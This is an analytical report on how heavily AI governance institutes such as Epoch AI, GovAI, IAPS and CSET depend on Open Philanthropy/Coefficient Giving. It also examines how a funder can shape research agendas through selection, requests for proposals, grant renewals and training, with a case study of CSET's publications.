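Epoch AI became much more dependent on a single funder in 2026. Coefficient Giving gave it $26.1 million between March and October, including a general grant of $22.7 million, about a third of the $68 million promised over three years. The only other donations listed for 2026 are two from SFF totaling $646,000, so Coefficient Giving supplied 98% of the listed donations. Its share of Epoch AI's total income will be somewhat lower because Epoch AI also earns money from clients. But to bring that share down to half, Epoch AI would need about $25 million from clients and other donors, which is five times what it spent in all of 2025. In January it had been looking for $3 million and thought it could make good use of another $10 million.

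An institute that depends heavily on one funder might still survive without that funder. Epoch AI kept more than half of what it raised in 2025, enough to pay for another year at the same level of spending. Coefficient Giving also relies on Epoch AI to some extent. Muehlhauser told Epoch AI that its reports were "a frequent source of parameter value estimates" for a new forecast of when transformative AI will arrive, and that AI timelines were a key question for Coefficient Giving's grantmaking.

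GovAI has less to fall back on, as far as its accounts show. It began ten years ago, was once part of the University of Oxford, and now has its main office in London. Its researchers study AI companies' safety policies, the use of AI in biological attacks and cybercrime, regulation in Britain, Europe and America, and the effects of AI on jobs. It spent $6.07 million in 2024 (GovAI, *Annual Report 2024*, 2025) and $11.9 million in 2025 (GovAI, *Annual Report 2025*, 2026). Its full-time staff grew from about 30 to 40 during 2025.

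Open Philanthropy lists three grants to GovAI in 2024, worth $3.5 million, and two in February 2025, worth $3.44 million. Good Ventures' *GovAI — General Support (June 2025)* records another $2.8 million. Open Philanthropy's grants equalled 58% of GovAI's spending in 2024 and at least 52% in 2025. The 2025 figure is a minimum because it excludes a grant made in May, and every extra million dollars would add eight percentage points. If the May grant was larger than about $625,000, GovAI's dependence on Open Philanthropy didn't fall from 2024 to 2025.

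This share could also be too high, because GovAI's annual reports give its spending but not its income, and a growing institute often raises more than it spends. If GovAI raised more than $12.5 million in 2025, the known grants were less than half of its income. GovAI addressed the question more directly in an older conflict-of-interest policy, written before it became legally independent in 2024: "So far, the majority of our funding has come from Open Philanthropy."

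About 60% of GovAI's spending in 2025, or roughly $7.1 million, went on staff. Without the $6.2 million in known grants, GovAI would have had $5.7 million to spend that year, too little to cover its payroll even with no other expenses. Its other named institutional funders in 2025 were Longview and SFF. SFF gave $756,000, according to Longterm Wiki, which was about 6% of GovAI's spending, and all but $60,000 of it was matching money.

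Among the small institutes, IAPS's dependence on this money is the hardest to measure. The think tank works on AI standards, international agreements and compute governance (controlling AI through the chips needed to build and run it). Good Ventures lists a grant of $3.01 million in January 2024 for salaries and running costs, and another of $828,000 in April for the same purposes. According to Good Ventures' *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)*, Open Philanthropy next recommended $11.5 million, about three times the 2024 total, over two years, or about $5.8 million a year.

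IAPS describes itself as a sponsored project of Rethink Priorities, a larger think tank that handles its operations and whose board oversees it. A sponsored project doesn't file its own tax return, so its income is mixed with its sponsor's. But IAPS probably gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving, unless it is about as large as GovAI. Coefficient Giving's $5.8 million a year would be less than half of IAPS's income only if IAPS received more than $11.5 million a year, which is nearly what GovAI spent in 2025 with 40 full-time staff.

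### Three harder cases

LawAI does legal research on subjects such as liability for harm caused by AI, the European Union's AI Act, and whether AI systems should be built to refuse illegal orders. Longterm Wiki's *Legal Priorities Project — General Support* records that Open Philanthropy gave it $170,000 for general support in June 2023, when it was called the Legal Priorities Project. That would pay for one or two lawyers. LawAI's staff grew from 20 to 28 in 2025, and it plans to grow by another 50% in 2026, according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026). The 2023 grant doesn't show who is paying for that growth.

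CNAS is a Washington think tank that mainly studies defence and foreign policy. In September 2021 Open Philanthropy recommended $101,187 over 18 months for a working group on the risks of military AI, according to Longterm Wiki. That is about $67,000 a year, less than the cost of one researcher. Coefficient Giving also lists CNAS among the think tanks it has supported to study AI security, including ways to enforce rules through chips. The 2021 grant was for different work, so it is not the total.

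The Carnegie Endowment has had its own money since Andrew Carnegie founded it in 1910. An outside grant for AI research could be very important to the few people who do that research but make little difference to the institution as a whole. As with RAND, the grant's share of the whole organisation's budget would not show how much its AI work depends on the grant.

The table puts the figures side by side, with amounts in millions of dollars and a dash where there is no usable figure.

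| Institute | AI subjects | Grants from Open Philanthropy / Coefficient Giving | Income or spending | Dependence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAND, 2025 | Many, mostly outside AI | 2.5 | 469.7 (income) | 0.5% |
| RAND's AI centre | AI policy, biosecurity, cybersecurity | 6.0 (2024) | — | — |
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Data on AI progress, benchmarks | 4.1 | about 7.4 (income) | 56% |
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Same | 8.6 | 10.3 (income) | 83% |
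| GovAI, 2024 | Company safety policies, regulation, threats | 3.5 | 6.1 (spending) | 58% of spending |
| GovAI, 2025 | Same, with more on jobs and American policy | at least 6.2 | 11.9 (spending) | at least 52% of spending |
| IAPS, from April 2025 | Standards, chips, international agreements | 5.8 a year | — | probably over half |
| LawAI | Liability, European and American AI law | 0.17 (2023) | — | — |
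| CNAS | Military AI, chip and model security | 0.07 a year (from 2021) | — | — |
| Carnegie Endowment | — | — | — | — |

### How many get only a minority from one source?

In October 2025, Coefficient Giving wrote that many of its top grantees wanted "only a minority of their funding" to come from a single source such as Good Ventures. It didn't name them, but it explained that a policy group might care because the source of its money affects how others see it and how much influence it has. In its 2024 report, GovAI also said that it wanted to rely less on "the relatively small number of donors who currently support our work" and planned to hire a professional fundraiser in 2025.

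Of the four institutes with enough data, only RAND clearly meets the aim. Epoch AI missed it in 2024 and 2025 and is much further from it in 2026. IAPS probably misses it. GovAI is close to the threshold and may or may not meet it. CNAS and the Carnegie Endowment are more likely to meet it because other donors support their extensive work outside AI, but this is a guess based on the kind of institution they are. CSET is a separate case.

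Epoch AI raised about $1.7 million from sources other than Open Philanthropy in 2025. If it had refused to take more than half of its income from one funder, it could have accepted only the same amount from Open Philanthropy, for a total of about $3.5 million, which is less than the $5 million it spent that year. An institute in this position has to choose between growing and being less dependent, and Epoch AI, GovAI and IAPS have all accepted larger grants.

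Even a second source of funding may not be fully separate from Open Philanthropy. Epoch AI received $646,000 from SFF in 2026, and some of that may have been Moskovitz's money, since he helped fund that year's main round.

### Rules about donors

Most of the institutes' published rules are about companies. GovAI's older policy ruled out donations from for-profit organisations, and IAPS has the same rule. Each also promised to refuse money that it believed might compromise its independence. These rules keep companies such as OpenAI and Google from funding the salaries of researchers who write about them. They don't limit a foundation's share of an institute's funding, and they probably increase it, because an institute that refuses company money has to raise more from the small group of philanthropists who fund AI safety.

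Epoch AI, by contrast, works for AI companies, governments and investors, and uses the profits to pay for public research. Before it takes on a project, it asks whether it will have "full editorial independence over publishable outputs", and it promises to disclose sponsorship and any agreement that gives a company access to data. It makes no policy recommendations and doesn't lobby, so funders have no official position to influence, though they could still affect which trends Epoch AI measures.

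Money from AI companies also caused trouble. OpenAI commissioned FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, and was the only AI company with access to it. Outside mathematicians wrote many of the problems, but Epoch AI disclosed OpenAI's role only to those who asked. In Epoch AI's *What is Epoch?* (2025), its director, Jaime Sevilla, called this a mistake and admitted that OpenAI's special access had reduced confidence in the results of OpenAI's models. He promised that Epoch AI would tell all future contributors about the funding and keep ownership of its benchmarks. So having a wider range of funders isn't necessarily safer if some of them have a direct interest in the results.

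The institutes differ most in how much they disclose. Epoch AI publishes the date and amount of nearly every donation of $70,000 or more, so anyone can estimate its dependence, though it may leave out paid work worth less than $30,000. RAND names everyone who gave or paid at least $100,000 but doesn't say how much each contributed. Its list includes National Philanthropic Trust, "as recommended by Coefficient Giving", but readers have to look up the size of the gifts on Good Ventures' grant pages. GovAI names its main funders without amounts. RAND states that its research is free of commercial, partisan and ideological bias whoever pays for it, and LawAI describes itself as independent and unaffiliated with any party. Outsiders can test these statements of principle only by reading the research.

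Boards are another possible route for influence. Ajeya Cotra, then on Open Philanthropy's staff, advised GovAI as a board member until 2024, and she was on Epoch AI's four-person board at the start of 2026. GovAI's current board includes Helen Toner, who runs CSET, another grantee. Under its older conflict-of-interest policy, GovAI asked staff and affiliates to stay out of decisions in which they had a moderate or strong conflict, and to offer no opinion if the conflict was strong. GovAI discussed this rule in connection with its founder, Allan Dafoe, who had moved to DeepMind, but it would also apply to a board member who worked for the main funder.

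## How can a funder shape research without giving orders?

A funder can change what a field studies without telling grantees what to write. It can choose people who already agree with it, found new institutes, publish a list of subjects, decide which grants to renew, train newcomers and leave some subjects unfunded. Grantees may also guess what it wants and change their plans accordingly.

Some of the agreement between a funder and its grantees comes from selection, which changes who has money but not what researchers think. Some comes from influence, when researchers study or conclude something they would not have without the funder. The funder and grantee may also have reached the same conclusion independently from the same evidence. All three can lead to the same list of publications.

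### Choosing people who already agree

Suppose a field has 100 research groups of equal size, and 20 of them hold view A, for example that AI could cause a catastrophe within 15 years. A funder backs half of those 20 groups and a tenth of the other 80. Of the 18 groups it funds, 10 (56%) hold A, even though nobody has changed their mind.

The result depends on how much more likely the A groups are to get a grant when they apply. Here they are five times as likely as the others (50% against 10%), so the odds that a group holds A are five times as high among grantees as in the whole field (5 to 4 instead of 1 to 4). That means 56% of grantees hold A, compared with 12% (10 of 82) of the groups without a grant. The money didn't change people's views, as papers from before the grants would show, but someone who compared only those two percentages might think it had.

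Selection can still change the field as a whole. If the unfunded groups shrink by half, the field shrinks to the size of 59 of the original groups, and those that hold view A make up 15 of the 59. View A's share rises from 20% to about 25%, or to about 32% if the funded groups also double in size. Officials looking for advice would then come across view A more often, even though no researcher had changed their view.

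A funder can favour groups that expect a catastrophe without seeking them out or wanting agreement. Such groups have probably thought harder about how to prevent one, so a funder that picked the best prevention plans would favour them. Berger and Oehlsen wrote that in its early years Open Philanthropy was so unsure what would help that it funded many people who disagreed about both the nature of the risks and the remedies.

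To an outsider, selection can look like a small circle of people who keep appearing in each other's organisations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes such a circle around the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve organisations that promotes independent testing of AI systems. One of its examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight. Hedley previously advised OpenAI on policy, held a research fellowship at CSET, directed the AI programme at Longview and co-founded the Forecasting Research Institute.

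Bak-Coleman connected most of these organisations, with a few exceptions, to the growth of effective altruist funding. But a young field has few experienced people, and some of them would sit on several boards whoever funded it. People with overlapping careers can also reach different conclusions. For example, the Forecasting Research Institute wrote the prize-winning essay that challenged Open Philanthropy's thinking.

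### Founding new institutes

A funder can also decide that an institute should exist and then look for someone to run it. Muehlhauser called this "active grantmaking" in *Help us find founders for new AI safety projects*. Staff work out what a project should do to fill a gap, search for a suitable founder and persuade that person to take the money. The founder can reshape the plan, but staff have already chosen the problem.

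Muehlhauser said that funders get no promising applications for most of the work they would like to see. His examples included better specifications of how AI models should behave, security software for AI companies, systems for reporting AI incidents, and technology to check whether countries are keeping to an AI treaty.

Coefficient Giving is putting more effort into proactive grants. Berger's March 2026 letter set a goal of making more of them to fill "the most important gaps we see". By September, staff were describing it as "part of our jobs to help create" organisations that should exist but don't. Coefficient Giving approved the $10 million for Tsimerman's institute 12 days after their first conversation.

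Project Tailwind invites founders to come forward. Coefficient Giving's *About Project Tailwind* compares the institutions the funder hopes for to aviation's accident investigators and finance's independent auditors. Founders have a fairly open choice of problem, but Coefficient Giving automatically filters out proposals that are not directly related to catastrophic risks from AI.

Some founders will have wanted to do the work for years and lacked only the money. Others will have left a different career because a grantmaker called them, and then the funder has clearly influenced what they work on, even if it doesn't affect what they conclude. In both cases, the public sees several institutes open soon after the funder has described a gap, each working on part of it. A new institute has no earlier papers to compare with its later ones, so an outsider has to look at what its founder and first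 employees wrote in their previous jobs, as is the case with CSET.

### Listing subjects in a request for proposals

The most detailed public statement of what the funder wants from governance researchers is a call for applications that closed on January 25, 2026. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* invited academics, nonprofits, companies and independent researchers from any country to apply for work on six subjects:

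- **Technical AI governance:** tools and technical findings that make rules easier to design or enforce, such as tests of AI models, controls on computing power and protection against the theft of models.
- **Policy development:** proposals for governments, in enough detail for officials to debate them and carry them out.
- **Frontier company policy:** practices that leading AI companies could adopt voluntarily or that governments could require, such as outside audits and commitments to stop at certain danger levels.
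- **International AI governance:** ways for many countries to govern AI together, and for the most important ones to cooperate.
- **Law:** questions such as liability and antitrust, and the drafting of AI laws.
- **Strategic analysis and threat modelling:** how AI could cause a catastrophe, when transformative AI might arrive and how quickly it would then improve.

The list covers most of the methods a policy researcher might use, but Coefficient Giving restricted the purpose of the research. It excluded governance work without "likely major relevance to global catastrophic risks from AI", and would consider exceptional proposals on other subjects only if they helped to reduce those risks. For example, a lawyer could probably have got money to study liability for a pandemic started with AI's help, but not liability for a biased hiring tool.

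Coefficient Giving also told applicants that familiarity with the thinking behind its AI grants "will likely improve applicants' odds of success", and suggested reading in a footnote. In the same sentence, it said that many strong applicants would hold views very different from those of most of its staff, who also disagree with one another. Applicants can know an argument well and still reject it. Coefficient Giving said that a good project might examine how strong the evidence is for an important claim about AI risk, or argue that a proposed policy would be unworkable or unwise.

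Sceptics could therefore have applied for money to show that the risks are exaggerated, but those who thought the subject was a distraction could not have applied to study something else.

The selection criteria had a similar effect. Staff looked for a plausible account of how the project would make a catastrophe less likely or less severe. They also looked for signs of good judgement, such as being "scope sensitive", which means giving more weight to harms that affect more people. Effective altruists use this phrase often, but applicants from other fields, such as labour law, might never have heard it.

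Other funders also publish lists of subjects. Ten foundations are offering $10 million through Humanity AI's *Open Call for Proposals*, whose subjects are education, work and the economy, and the humanities and arts. It invites projects in which workers, students or artists set the agenda. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI*, a call run with Macroscopic, offered about $10 million for work on how countries other than the United States and China can make AI safer, and included a reading list and exclusions. Funders normally list the subjects they want to support, but a list matters more when most of the field's money is awarded according to it.

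The best measurement of how much such a list can influence what researchers work on comes from medicine. In *The Elasticity of Science*, Myers (2020) studied targeted calls from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency. Myers scored how closely each call matched each scientist's past publications, giving extra weight to rare topics that appeared in both, and then looked at who applied. Across 20.2 million pairs of scientists and calls, the average chance of applying was about 1 in 1,800. Myers also corrected for larger awards attracting more competitors.

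Scientists strongly preferred funding calls close to their existing work, according to a working paper whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018). Persuading them to accept a project one standard deviation less similar to their past work took a fourfold increase in expected funding, or an extra $1 million a year.

One standard deviation is a small step. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in monkeys. For that scientist, developing a vaccine against the monkey counterpart of HIV would be about one standard deviation further away than testing a dengue vaccine in monkeys. Money made scientists more likely to apply, but much less than similarity did. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a call had roughly 100 times the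 effect of being at the 80th percentile.

If AI governance researchers behave like these scientists, an open call mostly selects people who already study the listed subjects. But they can probably change subjects more easily than the scientists can. A biologist may need new equipment, and a single machine often costs more than $100,000, while a lawyer who moves from privacy to AI liability mainly needs time to read. Independent AI policy researchers also have fewer alternatives than the NIH scientists, who could take their own ideas to the agency's large general competitions.

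If a funder's list of topics influences researchers, work on those topics should increase among groups that used to write about other things. If the increase comes only from groups that were already publishing on them, the list has mostly helped the funder find grantees. The Astralis call closed on October 23, 2026, so this could be checked against papers on middle powers published over the next two years.

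Coefficient Giving expects to open more governance calls but has not decided when. It moved staff time from this one to gaps that staff identify themselves. By October 2024, it already had so many applications that staff raised the bar and began to reject some they would previously have taken further. NIH staff told Myers they used targeted calls similarly, to fill "portfolio gaps" where the agency had no active grants. An open call lets outsiders suggest projects that staff haven't thought of. When staff start from their own list of gaps, the choice of subject depends more on what they believe.

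### Renewing or ending grants

In the governance call, Coefficient Giving usually preferred to make first grants of $200,000 to $2 million a year for one or two years, then consider a renewal, possibly a larger one, once it had more evidence of success. An institute therefore has to show fairly soon that its work is valuable by the funder's standards.

General support gives a grantee more freedom than a project grant, but it is harder to get. Coefficient Giving expected organisations with general support to plan work similar to their past successes, and advised those with very different plans to apply for a project grant. So the institutes with the most freedom over their spending are ones whose work the funder already likes.

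Grantmakers can also suggest changes before they approve a grant. They might ask for a budget that expands one line of work and shrinks another, propose a new staff position, or make the second half of the money depend on milestones. The advice may well be good, and the grantee can refuse it, but refusing is harder for an institute that relies on the funder as heavily as GovAI does.

Public grant lists show renewals but not refusals, so outsiders see only part of a funder's influence. If a grant ended soon after an institute published an unwelcome finding, it might look like punishment, but the work could have been poor or the institute could have found money elsewhere. Researchers' choices after the money stops are more informative. ACSH, a science advocacy group, reported from Myers's working paper that many scientists returned to their earlier interests when a targeted award ended, so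 the money had redirected their work for a few years without changing those interests.

### Guessing what the funder wants

Researchers who need a grant will try to work out what the funder likes. Coefficient Giving's call for applications recommended background reading but said that most people who sent in a short first application would get no feedback. Applicants who were turned down could only compare their idea with the reading list and with projects that had won grants, and would most naturally conclude that their next idea should look more like those.

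Existing grantees have more contact with the staff, but they can misread what they hear. They may take a grantmaker's casual remark more seriously than the grantmaker intended, and they can come away from a meeting where they discussed the year's policy priorities with a strong impression of what will get money.

This kind of influence leaves almost no written record, because no one has to ask for anything and the researcher may not notice making the adjustment. *The ‘snowball effect’*, an interview study about alcohol companies' support for early-career researchers, notes that there is little research on how scientists decide whether to seek industry money. Anonymous surveys might help detect the influence. If researchers supported by a funder were more critical of its priorities in private than in print, and researchers with other funding were not, a likely cause would be that the first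 group was guessing what the funder wanted.

Grantees' guesses about what a funder wants can also go out of date. Open Philanthropy was wary of AI regulation in 2016 and much more favourable to it by 2025. Grantees who followed its published views should have changed their own after it did, while those who reached their own conclusions could have changed earlier, later or not at all.

### Training newcomers

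Changing direction is hard mainly for researchers who already have a laboratory, publication record or reputation to give up. A student has none of these, so a modest fellowship may draw them into a field when even a very large grant could not do so ten years later.

Open Philanthropy has paid for training since the field was small. In 2019 it gave $250,000 to a student side project that became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. The first group had five fellows, and MATS now takes around 100 at a time, several times a year. It admits 4–7% of applicants and reports that more than 80% of its former fellows work full-time in AI safety and security. The 2026 governance call also offered money for fellowships, mentoring and courses on the same six subjects.

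The effects may take years to appear, and by then it can look as if researchers reached the same priorities independently. A former fellow might work at a university or a government institute with no money from Coefficient Giving and still study the questions the fellowship introduced. Counting this person as a researcher "paid by others" would underestimate the funder's influence.

People who apply for an AI safety fellowship usually care about AI safety already, so comparing former fellows with graduates in general would exaggerate the effect of training. It would be fairer to compare applicants whom a programme only just accepted with those it only just rejected. The two groups start out with similar interests and ability, so if they are studying very different things five years later, the fellowship is probably the reason. Because admission rates are so low, there should be many applicants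 close to the line.

### Leaving subjects unfunded

Papers that go unwritten for lack of money leave no evidence, but research on corporate sponsors shows how much these gaps can matter. At a workshop recorded in the National Academies' *Sponsor Influences on the Quality and Independence of Health Research* (2023), Lisa Bero of the University of Colorado described a review she did with Fabbri and other colleagues of how sponsors affect research agendas.

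Of the 36 studies reviewed, nineteen compared the topics of research funded by different sponsors and showed that companies tend to favour questions about products and activities that can make money. Seven used companies' internal documents, which described strategies for reshaping whole fields around topics that supported the companies' legal and political positions. The other ten used surveys and interviews of researchers, who were generally aware that a sponsor could affect their priorities.

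Food companies provide a simple example. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* cites a study by Fabbri and colleagues, which found that 40% of projects with food industry sponsors were about lack of exercise and 10% were about highly processed food. Even if every one of those exercise studies were accurate, together they would draw attention away from what the sponsors sell.

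The comparison with Open Philanthropy is limited. A food company has an obvious reason to avoid research on processed food, whereas Open Philanthropy explains its focus by the number of people a catastrophe would harm. The 19 comparisons of topics also don't separate influence from selection, because a company could have found scientists who already studied exercise. The internal documents are much better evidence, and they are public largely because of lawsuits. American cases against tobacco companies led to the release of more than 70 million pages. Outsiders have no comparable archive for Open Philanthropy.

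A subject missing from one funder's grants may be well covered by others. Open Philanthropy gave job losses a low priority partly because it expected them to attract more attention elsewhere, and Humanity AI now funds work on that subject. To find neglected subjects, one would have to compare what every funder supports with what researchers say they would study with unrestricted money.

### Telling influence from selection and independent agreement

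The most obvious test of a funder's influence is to compare its grantees with other researchers, and this has worked well in medicine. *How Basic Scientists Help the Pharmaceutical Industry Market Drugs* describes a Cochrane Collaboration systematic review that combined 48 papers on studies of drugs and medical devices. Industry-sponsored studies were more likely than others to report that a product worked and less likely to find harms.

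AI governance has no equivalent of a drug trial, where different teams measure the same outcome. Researchers who disagree about export controls on chips may be answering different questions. In the example of the 100 groups, selection alone would produce a gap of 44 percentage points between funded and unfunded groups. The comparison therefore needs to include what both sets of groups wrote before the funding began.

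Any estimate of a funder's influence has to allow for other reasons researchers change subjects. The Research on Research Institute's *Why researchers change direction* lists several, including professional networks and access to materials. Some events also affect everyone in a field, as the release of ChatGPT in 2022 did by giving every AI policy researcher a reason to reconsider what to study. Suppose that over the next three years, the share of papers about catastrophic risk rose from 20% to 50% among a funder's grantees, and from 20% to 40% among similar researchers with other funders. About 20 points of the grantees' 30-point rise would probably have happened anyway, and the other 10 or so could be attributed to the funder.

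A funder's influence on what researchers study needs to be tested separately from its influence on what they conclude. More than one explanation can be true of the same institute. For example, a funder might choose a director who already agrees with it, and the director's junior staff might then learn to write what will get the grant renewed.

| Observation | If the cause is influence | If the cause is selection | If they agree independently |
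|---|---|---|---|
| Grantees' work before their first grant | Different subjects or views | Much the same as afterwards | Much the same as afterwards, and common among people who never applied |
| What happens when the funder changes its position | Existing grantees follow, and other researchers don't | Existing grantees stay where they are, and new ones fit the new position | Grantees and others move at about the same time, some of them before the funder |
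| What researchers do after a grant ends | They go back to earlier subjects | They continue if they can find the money | They continue, often with money from funders who hold other views |
| Rate of dissent from the funder's views | Falls after the grant begins, and is lower in print than in anonymous surveys | Low from the start, and steady | About the same as among other researchers |
| Comparison with researchers paid by others | A gap opens after the grants begin | The gap was already there | Little or no gap |
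| Applicants only just accepted and only just rejected | Their subjects or views grow apart | Their views stay alike, though the rejected applicants may publish less | Their views stay alike |

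## Did CSET's research follow the views of its main funder?

CSET's research followed Open Philanthropy's views only in part. Its best-known work is about China, computer chips and military AI, and much of it treats America's technological lead as something to protect. When Open Philanthropy funded CSET's launch, it hoped the think tank would make officials less preoccupied with that lead. CSET has also studied AI accidents and the dangers of advanced systems, which are closer to the funder's concerns. Helen Toner, who worked for Open Philanthropy before she helped found CSET, did much of that research. The overlap with the funder's views probably comes more from the choice of people than from pressure on them.

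### Three grants worth $101.9 million

Open Philanthropy gave CSET $55 million over five years in January 2019, $8 million in January 2021 and $38.92 million over three years in August 2021. The August grant was for general support, though Open Philanthropy intended it "particularly" for work on security and AI. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology* (2021) lists the same amount for the August grant.

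Some accounts put the August grant at $42 million. CSET announced at the time that its main funder was increasing its grant by that amount, and The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, repeated the figure. It is about $3 million more than Open Philanthropy's own figure for August, perhaps because the agreement with the university covered some money that Open Philanthropy recorded elsewhere. Another circulated figure, $97 million, is the sum of the $42 million and the original $55 million, and leaves out the January 2021 grant. That total is too low, because CSET's *2023 Annual Report* lists Open Philanthropy as the only donor in its band for gifts of more than $100 million.

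CSET's *Funding Policy* groups donors by the total each has given, which sets lower and upper limits on the share that could have come from Open Philanthropy. Six donors have given between $1 million and $10 million, including the Hewlett Foundation, which publishes its grants. Its *Georgetown University For The CyberAI Program* (2019) lists $2 million, its 2022 page for the same programme lists $3 million, and *Georgetown University For The Center For Security And Emerging Technology* (2024) lists $275,000. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

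| Donors | Lowest possible total | Highest possible total |
|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 101.9 | 101.9 |
| Hewlett | 5.3 | 5.3 |
| Five others that gave $1–10 million each | 5.0 | 50.0 |
| One that gave $500,000–$1 million | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Six that gave $200,000–$500,000 each | 1.2 | 3.0 |
| Ten that gave $15,000–$200,000 each | 0.2 | 2.0 |
| Six that gave $2,500–$15,000 each | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| **Total** | **114.1** | **163.3** |
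| **Open Philanthropy's share** | **89%** | **62%** |

Open Philanthropy's true share is probably well above 62%, since a share that low would require each of the five other large donors to have given almost $10 million. Two of them, the Musk Foundation and the NobleReach Foundation, had each given no more than $6 million by the end of 2023. The narrower bands CSET published for that year put Open Philanthropy's share at 83–92%. If the five have given an average of $3 million each, Open Philanthropy's share to date is about 80%. CSET has therefore depended on Open Philanthropy about as heavily as Epoch AI did in 2025, but for much longer and for far more money.

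### What Open Philanthropy wanted, and whom it chose

Open Philanthropy made the first grant mainly because it thought officials would soon need good advice about AI. It expected more frequent demands for government action, and thought the effects of a funding decision or a new rule would depend on details nobody could yet foresee. The dangers that most concerned it were accidents and what it called "emergent effects", which come from the way countries react to one another. Examples were an arms race and a first strike by a country that feared losing its weapons if it waited.

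The grant page also says that CSET planned to assess technology around the world, "with particular focus on developments in countries of interest to U.S. policy communities", write reports and briefings with practical options, and train people for policy jobs. In 2019, those countries obviously included China. So Open Philanthropy knew it was paying for research on America's rivals, even though it thought national security officials worried too much about staying ahead of them. In his 2020 review, Muehlhauser gave "great power technology competition" as an example of the issues CSET would advise on.

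Open Philanthropy had several reservations. It feared that CSET might encourage premature regulation, and that the risks of advanced AI might still be too poorly understood for anyone to give useful advice. It also relied heavily on Jason Matheny, CSET's first director, who had run IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services, and belonged to a commission on AI that Congress had set up. Open Philanthropy thought he was unusually attentive to the risks of new technology. Citing his years in global health, it also believed that he broadly shared its interest in doing as much good as possible for the money. If he left, it wrote, it would have to reconsider its "support for, and alignment with, the future plans for CSET".

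The word "alignment" suggests that Open Philanthropy meant to keep comparing CSET's plans with its own aims. Matheny did leave in 2021, for posts in the Biden White House, where other CSET staff also went. Dewey Murdick, a founding member who had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security, replaced him. Open Philanthropy recommended the $38.92 million that August, so it was apparently satisfied with CSET under a different director. Murdick told The Hoya that the first funding had been a risk and the new funding was "a validation".

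The known grants to CSET end there. Open Philanthropy began supporting Matheny's work at RAND in 2023. It may have had more confidence in Matheny than in CSET, which he had left, but CSET also had enough money to last until 2025 and may not have asked for more.

CSET's first staff came from several fields, and Toner was the only one of the eight people on the grant page who had come from Open Philanthropy's staff. She had advised policymakers and grantmakers on AI there and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing. William Hannas had analysed Chinese science and technology for the CIA. Ben Buchanan had written a book on cybersecurity and relations between states. Michael Sulmeyer had worked at the Pentagon on arms control and strategic stability (keeping rival powers from having a reason to strike first).

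These people knew about China, cybersecurity and strategic stability before the grant, and Hannas was still writing about Chinese AI for CSET in 2025. Comparing their work before and after the grant suggests that most of CSET's early agenda came from the funder's selection of researchers rather than from changes in what they studied. The grant did increase the amount of this research. CSET grew from two people to 63 full-time staff in five years, and some of them would probably have worked on something else without it.

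### What CSET has published

CSET's publication lists show roughly how it has divided its effort. Of 48 items from parts of 2020 to 2025, 18 are translations (17 of Chinese documents and one digest of Russian documents). The table below sorts the other 30, which are reports, data studies, testimony and comments to government agencies, by main subject.

| Period | Chips and China | Military use | Workforce | Biotech | Cyber | AI risk | Other |
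|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June–July 2020 | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| October–November 2021 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| February, September and November 2022 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| December 2022–January 2023 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| November 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| July 2024 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| April–June 2025 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
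| **Total** | **7** | **1** | **8** | **1** | **1** | **4** | **8** |

The sample is too small and uneven to show trends from year to year (CSET published more than 50 reports in 2023 alone). But AI risk is clearly a minority subject, with four of the 30 items, and those four cover more than catastrophes. One is a comment CSET sent in September 2022 on a government framework for managing AI risks. Another, in CSET's *Reports* for January 2023, is a study CSET did with OpenAI and Stanford researchers on how language models could spread disinformation.

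About half of the 30 concern China, chips or America's competitive position, including many of the workforce studies. CSET's *Reports* for the summer of 2020 include a study of 208 professional associations through which China seeks technology from Chinese people abroad, and a comparison of how other rich countries attract AI talent. The research agenda CSET published for its workforce team in November 2021 had the goal that the United States "maintains its competitive advantage in AI talent". A year later, CSET used 6.8 million job postings to study demand for AI workers in China.

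Six of the eight publications that CSET highlighted in its annual reports for 2023 and 2024 are also about China or military use. The 2023 report featured four publications, which covered American investment in Chinese AI companies, technology companies' part in the war in Ukraine, AI purchases by the American and Chinese militaries, and a way to classify the harms AI causes. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) listed its four most widely read publications, which were a guide to how language models work, a study of AI in an American army corps, a study of Chinese views on AI warfare, and an analysis of Huawei's AI chips.

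CSET did more on AI risk than these lists suggest. According to CSET's page *Helen Toner*, Toner and Jacob Steinhardt wrote in June 2020 about testing AI before it is used in high-stakes settings. Steinhardt was one of the three researchers Karnofsky had relied on in 2016. Toner then worked on a brief about how the damage from AI accidents could grow and on a series of papers on AI safety, the fifth of which came out in June 2024. In July 2023, CSET and Google DeepMind held a workshop on the risks of the most advanced models.

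Toner also ran CSET's Foundational Research Grants, a programme worth several million dollars that paid outside technical researchers. Its subjects included protecting AI from attack, making sure general-purpose systems work as intended, and letting outsiders examine private models. One grantee, the nonprofit OpenMined, set up a test in 2024 that let the British government examine an Anthropic model without exposing the company's secrets. The programme's subjects are close to the aims Berger and Oehlsen described in 2025, though CSET had been pursuing them for years by then.

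### Accidents or superiority?

Open Philanthropy wanted advice that took accidents and arms races seriously. CSET's chip research is the hardest to judge by that standard. CSET says it was the first to show how important advanced chips were for AI and American security, and that its maps of the supply chain revealed ways to limit China's access. It also says this work informed several administrations' thinking about controls on chipmaking equipment. After the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, CSET studied what the government could do about Chinese customers who used those chips through cloud services.

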